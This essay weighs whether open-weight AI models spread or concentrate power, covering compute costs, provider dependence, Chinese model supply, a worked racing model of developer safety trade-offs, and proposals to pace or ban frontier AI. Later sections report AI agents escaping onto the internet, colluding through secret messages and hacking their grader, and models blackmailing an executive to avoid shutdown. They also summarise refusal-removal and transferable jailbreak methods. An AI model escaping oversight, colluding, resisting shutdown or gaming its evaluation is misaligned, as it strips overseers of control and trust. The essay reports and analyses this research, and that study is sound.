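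Costs are also falling. If they kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, running a model as good as GLM-5.2 all year would cost about $26,000 next year and $2,000 the year after. In *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a developer who once trained small models on chips in a basement looks forward to running a private assistant there. But the large company's costs would fall too, so it could still run thousands of times as many copies as the university.

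### What one copy gives its holder

How much that inequality matters depends on the task. A dissident planning a protest needs one private copy of a good model, and so does a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site. Thousands more copies would add little for either.

But the number of copies matters a great deal for work that is easy to divide among them, such as searching millions of programs for flaws, running experiments or sending voters personal messages. On such work, 218,000 copies could do as much in an hour as the university's five could in five years. Open weights therefore do more to protect people's independence than to give them equal power.

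The comparison with open-source software leaves out this difference. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter in which technology companies defend open models, says that early open-source programmers created a shared foundation of knowledge that others built on. But many of those programs ran well on an ordinary computer, so a student with a copy could do nearly everything with it that a large company could.

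Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, which became a selling point after the US order of June 2026. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models. Users are fully protected only on their own hardware, because a cloud company can still turn off a rented machine, though a customer with the weights can take them to another cloud company.

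Open models also push prices down, even for people who never use them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. That understates the gap, since CAISI found a much wider one on a private programming test. Still, a closed company has to charge less if its customers can switch to a model that is nearly as good.

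### Why most companies still use three providers

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimates that three providers handle about 88% of the requests that software in use at American businesses sends to language models through online services. Hrant Kostanyan cites this estimate in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He works for Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models and would gain customers if businesses worried about this concentration.

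The 88% figure may understate the use of open models, because a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to send requests to any provider. It also covers only American businesses. Mozilla found open models far more popular among developers who use OpenRouter. But good open models have been free to download for years, so the figure is still strong evidence that publishing weights doesn't by itself spread use evenly. Many businesses will pay for a better model and for someone else to maintain the hardware.

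Kostanyan also warns that one fault or price change at a dominant provider could harm thousands of businesses at once. He compares this to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Open weights reduce this danger only if people choose different models. If most of them download the same one, they are all exposed to its flaws, and nobody can force them all to install a fix.

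### National independence and the Chinese supply

A government that holds a model's weights can keep using the model without a foreign company's permission, but it still needs computers to run it on. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A government that runs a Chinese model on an American company's cloud depends on the United States for computing capacity and on China for new models.

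An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. The equipment gave those countries cheap access but left them reliant on the supplier. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, and managed it only with help from a second Chinese supplier. Open weights could create similar reliance if a country also buys chips, cloud services and technical support from the country that produced the model.

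American politicians have a similar worry about their own economy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. It called the models' release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later cost billions of dollars.

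Switching AI models is easier than the comparison with network equipment suggests. Replacing a phone network means sending engineers to thousands of sites, while a company can often change AI models by editing its software and repeating its tests. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops publishing new ones, though the user loses access to later versions. That loss matters most in fields such as computer security, where attackers will have newer models.

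Chinese developers may well stop releasing the weights of their best models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included banning public release. It describes Beijing's draft export controls in October as a possible turn away from open weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) suggests instead that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it could stop them.

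Developers can also tighten the terms for new models without withdrawing old ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3.

Users would have alternatives if they lost access to the Chinese models. In September, RedMonk (2026) named Thinking Machines and Nvidia as rare exceptions to Chinese dominance among the largest open models, and Meta, Reflection AI and Amazon have since published models of their own. By Raschka's December measurements, losing the Chinese models would have put users of open weights about three months further behind the best closed models. That delay would be serious for a security team but minor for a school or a hospital.

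Users would find it harder to continue developing models on their own. As Landay of Stanford HAI points out, open weights let people run a model but don't give them all they need to build the next one. Even to train a published model further, they need compute and skilled staff.

Hedlin wants the US government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models, to be paid only when they deliver models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This would give other countries a second source of strong models, so neither the US nor China could cut off the supply alone. But the US government would choose the standards and could stop paying.

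### If one laboratory's AI improves itself

Mark Zuckerberg's case for openness depends on a balance of power, and he admits that self-improving AI could destroy that balance. In Meta's August essay, he imagines an AI that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. He also thinks that any lab that refused to let its AI use a lot of compute for self-improvement would fall behind.

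That fraction could be about 1% if one laboratory got 100 times as much from each chip as everyone else did. In general, a laboratory that has a share s of the world's compute and gets m times as much from each chip outweighs the rest once s × m is greater than 1 − s. A laboratory with 10% of the world's compute, the lower estimate of OpenAI's share, would need to be just over nine times as efficient as the others.

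Zuckerberg considers whether several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time and check one another, but he doubts that people can count on such systems to be benevolent. His main answer is to build much more compute. Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies would spend enough of it on self-improvement to stay competitive, and people would direct "the significant majority" towards their own goals.

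More chips would not be enough if one laboratory stayed a hundred times as efficient as the rest, since it could do more with 1% of the world's compute than they could with the other 99%. The plan works only if the laboratories serving the public stay nearly as efficient as the leader. Zuckerberg says competitors copy most innovations within months, which gives some reason to expect this. But an AI that was improving itself quickly might gain a decisive lead in that time.

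The proposed split is also hard to keep, and Zuckerberg suggests no way to enforce it. By his own reasoning, a laboratory that devotes less compute to self-improvement than its rivals will fall behind, so each has a reason to take compute from its users. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That work was not recursive self-improvement, but it shows how much compute competition can take from users even before such a race begins.

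Publishing weights could help spread power if the weights contained the efficiency gains, since everyone could then get more from their own chips. But the leading laboratory would have the least reason to publish, and Meta keeps its own best model closed. Zuckerberg's answer therefore relies on a few very large companies balancing one another, and Meta is one of the five biggest owners of compute. This is close to Amodei's view that compute determines who has power.

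### Public compute and other ways to spread power

If chips are the main limit, governments could pay for more people to use them. Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He says that universities essentially cannot get frontier-scale compute and that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

Helping universities run existing models would be much cheaper. With 10,000 H200s, a public data centre could give 250 universities five copies of GLM-5.2 each. That would cost about $107 million a year if the government could match the cloud giants' costs, or about $427 million at Spheron's prices. Britain already has a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Public compute on this scale would support independent research and scrutiny, but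 it wouldn't rival that of the largest companies.

Public compute could also give the government a new kind of control, because a minister who controlled access could punish a university that criticized the government, or an opposition party, by refusing it. To prevent this, an independent body would need to allocate computing time under rules that ministers could not change at short notice.

In an essay for Fortune (2026), the Liberman brothers propose doing without central owners. They describe Gonka, a network they built in which many independent operators contribute chips for running models. They argue that it could limit the big cloud companies' power without matching their size, because customers would have an alternative. This is plausible for everyday use. But if the five biggest owners of compute stayed out, the network could draw on at most 29% of the world's total, and the operators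 who invested the most might come to dominate it.

Davidson and colleagues want opposition parties and auditors to have guaranteed access to AI models. Such access can give people the newest closed model, which open weights rarely do, and the provider supplies the chips to run it. Someone can still withdraw that access, so an open model remains useful as a backup.

Amodei would rather limit the leaders directly. He says that Anthropic's preferred version of "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal to control the pace of AI development, would slow the best models while letting developers who are behind keep catching up. That would narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else, including open-weight developers, and it would restrain Anthropic too. But a government would have to know which models were the best, including unreleased ones. Slowing the American frontier also would not narrow the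 hardware gap between a university with five machines and a company with 218,000.

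## Does the number of developers change the risk of losing control of AI?

Sharing chips and models spreads power only if the AI does what its users want. If an advanced system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct it, who owns it matters much less. The question is then whether more developers make it more likely that someone builds such a system, and whether anyone could contain it.

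Keeping AI in a few hands doesn't by itself remove the risk of losing control of it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies don't have it under control either. Even a government that fully trusted its leading laboratory would have to ask whether the laboratory had time to be careful.

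### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, modelled developers who each want to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by skimping on safety. The race works as follows:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
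3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' caution makes no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

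Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is seε/μ. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and at that level no team wants to change its safety.

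If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. In every case s stops at 1. Writing k for en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Whose capability teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, otherwise 0 |
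| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is below k, otherwise k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, which is complete safety. With five teams, each chooses s = 2/5, so the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The other cases, all with μ = 2, are:

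| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all these cases, but reducing enmity can offset much of the increase. When everyone knows everyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

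The risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. A team has a reason to take more risks with safety if it learns that it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. This is a reason against publishing detailed reports of each laboratory's progress, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

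More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than cutting corners on safety, a larger race is less likely to be won by a weak team that cut corners. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has no regulators and only one winner, and it leaves out any harm the losers' AIs might do. It also includes only teams that could finish first. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI has not joined the race unless they also have the compute and staff to build a better one. The model is therefore much better evidence about the effect of having more frontier laboratories than about the effect of more people having copies of an AI.

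### How openness tightens the race

Openness can still make the race closer. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers a case in which developers promptly publish their code and research. Because they then share the same methods, they differ mainly in their compute and data, so more of them are near the front.

In the racing model, this is like lowering μ, which narrows the range of the teams' capabilities. If μ drops from 2 to 1, the risk with two teams at full enmity rises from 0% to 50% in the first case, from 33% to 67% in the second, and from 42% to 67% in the third. These increases are almost as large as those from adding three more teams.

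Bostrom worries most that the leader in a close race cannot pause without risking its lead. Some of the work of controlling an AI may be possible only once the AI exists. If that work took six months, a careless team might overtake a careful one that stopped to do it. The leader might also be unable to use a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, as in the unilateralist's curse.

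Open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading models, so they would probably overtake a leader that paused for six months. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are less than three months apart, so one of the leader's closed rivals would probably overtake it first. Stopping open releases would therefore give the leader little extra time unless its closed rivals paused too.

Openness also lets more people work on safety. Bostrom notes that outsiders can improve an AI's abilities as well as its safety, so their help might just speed up both. He gives two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers get much clearer feedback about what their AI can do than about whether it is safe, so they can easily fool themselves about its safety. And outsiders who don't profit from the AI may care more about the public benefit of making it safe.

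He also thinks developers would have less reason to rush if they expected to share the benefits of a rival's success. He suggests they could hold shares in one another or do joint research. In the racing model, these arrangements would lower e.

Bostrom concludes that developers should share safety methods and be open about their goals, but he is much more worried about publishing code and research when advanced AI is near. A developer could publish its work early on and stop later, but if everyone knows it can stop, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the most powerful AI.

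### Would rival AIs check one another?

A single project would end the race between developers but leave one system whose failure nobody else could contain. In an August 2026 essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg instead proposes that people and businesses have AI agents with different goals, and that several frontier laboratories build models with different values, so that each AI has others to check it.

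An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose any developer's AI has a 10% chance of a serious control flaw:

- A single project has a 10% chance of disaster.
- With five AIs whose flaws are independent, if any three sound ones can contain the rest, the chance falls to about 0.9%.
- If a single flawed AI can do irreversible damage before the others react, the chance with five rises to 41%.
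- If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that all the AIs share, the risk cannot fall below 5%, however many there are.

More developers therefore make people safer only if the AIs fail for different reasons and the sound ones can stop the others in time.

Bostrom doubts both conditions. AIs copied or adapted from the same template may share a flaw, and open development encourages such copying because laboratories can reuse one another's work. Rival AIs might also restrain one another without protecting people, and he points out that competition among early humans did not protect the other human species living alongside them. Even if AIs did balance one another, the balance might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

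Zuckerberg also argues that people won't trust an agent with private information if it works against them, so developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents. But popularity is weak evidence of this. People could happily use an agent for years to book travel and write letters without learning what it would do if it had a chance to escape human control. Billions of agents could also run on one company's model, and a flaw in that model would then affect nearly all of them, whatever goals their owners had set.

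### Do AIs trained alike fail alike?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), more than 1,000 agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

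Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, but acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents have happened there and elsewhere.

These agents came from one company rather than competing ones, so the incident doesn't directly test Zuckerberg's proposal. But it shows that many AIs won't necessarily check one another, and may help one another break the rules.

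Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

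*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, examined behaviour closer to an attempt to escape control than wrong answers in a test are. It put 16 models from several companies in a fictional office, where each learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and these five are now old. Still, five companies had separately built models with the same serious fault.

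Models with a shared origin can also pass on faults in ways that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models, so variety among base models gives some protection.

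AIs trained in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways, and AIs from different developers are more alike than one would expect from the number of companies. If many companies adapt the same open-weight model, they add very little variety. A new laboratory that trains its own model from scratch adds more, but it may also add another competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

### What open weights have taught safety researchers

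Open weights let outsiders examine the calculations inside a model, which closed services rarely allow.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open models when they read harmful and harmless requests, and found in each model a single pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Safety researchers learned how shallow the models' refusal training was, and other people soon used the method to strip refusals from open models.

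Researchers have also used open-weight models to find faults in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of apparent nonsense that defeated those models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though much less often on Claude. Developers of closed models could then start work on a weakness that criminals might otherwise have found first.

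Researchers with only closed access to a model can sometimes discover a problem but not explain it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced similar behaviour in an open model and found an internal pattern associated with it. Removing that pattern also largely corrected versions of the model that had learned to misbehave from different data.

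A developer's own staff can do such experiments on a closed model. Open weights let many other researchers do them without the developer's permission and check one another's results. But these researchers can study only published models, and a dangerous new tendency may appear first in an internal one. Outsiders need access to the laboratory to find it there.

Astral Codex Ten also suggests that open models' lag behind closed ones offers some safety. If closed AI turned out to be well aligned and open AI dangerous, the closed systems would have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. That would help only if the laboratories had solved alignment first.

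### Frontier laboratories as the more immediate danger

Worrying about open weights may distract from the developers who are furthest ahead. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement leading to an AI that nobody can contain. Current open-weight models are not capable enough to start this process, and smaller laboratories lack the compute for it. The frontier laboratories have better internal models and far more chips, so danielms calls for governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights.

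The point about compute is sound, although it comes from someone who works for a company that serves open-weight models and would suffer from a ban. But the argument applies only to loss of control. A model far too weak to improve itself can still help someone break into a hospital's computers. And if frontier development continues, open-weight developers may match today's internal models within a year or so.

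Some people who fear loss of control still want careful companies to stay ahead of the others. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin summarises a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, careful companies would race to get as far ahead as possible, pause together just before AI became dangerously capable, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

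The racing model partly supports this plan, since a leader with a large enough margin can take full safety precautions and still win. But in the model the lead is set by chance, while real companies get ahead by going faster, which pushes their rivals to go faster too.

Buterin objects that this plan is equivalent to racing for national dominance, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Rivals can believe this about themselves just as sincerely, so they wouldn't slow down out of respect for the leader's good intentions. His objection doesn't show that all developers are equally careful.

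### Proposals to pace or halt development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow development deliberately, but they didn't ask for a halt. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so leaders of the competing companies were themselves saying that competition stops any of them from slowing down alone.

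In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and act on their own, so he argues that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

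He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A company in front has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its position. The slowdown Anthropic prefers would let those behind catch up, which partly answers the objection. But it could also leave more developers level at the front, which, judging by the racing model, would make the race more dangerous whenever it resumed.

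Others think nobody should build such systems until people know how to control them. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

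The ban would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might already include some commercial models. It could also be hard on open-weight developers, who cannot control how people modify their models.

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he believes that developers can build powerful AI safely. He would instead require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators by law, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Supporters of a ban can reply that they dispute his claim that developers can build it safely, and that he would lose an enormous business if he were wrong.

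### Why a halt would need enforcement

Promises to take precautions are not enough, because a developer gains by breaking an agreement that its rivals keep. Suppose two teams in the racing model, with μ = 1 and e = 1, agree to take every precaution. Each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 to each, with no risk of disaster. If one team secretly lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%, and the race's value to that team rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. The race's value to the other team falls to 0.32, and the chance of disaster rises to about 14%.

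Sanders's office says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each already promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The companies could answer that their promises do not apply yet, but competitors cannot rely on those promises as long as each company decides for itself when they apply.

A national law wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, who might take the lead. An international halt would need a way to find hidden training runs and a penalty that would deter even a powerful state. Sanders and Casar propose agreements and export controls for this purpose. An agency able to inspect every frontier laboratory and destroy its models would hold great power, so courts and legislatures would have to watch it closely.

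As long as only a few companies can train frontier models, inspectors could concentrate on those companies' data centres without inspecting schools, hospitals or most users of open-weight models. That advantage will fade as training gets cheaper.
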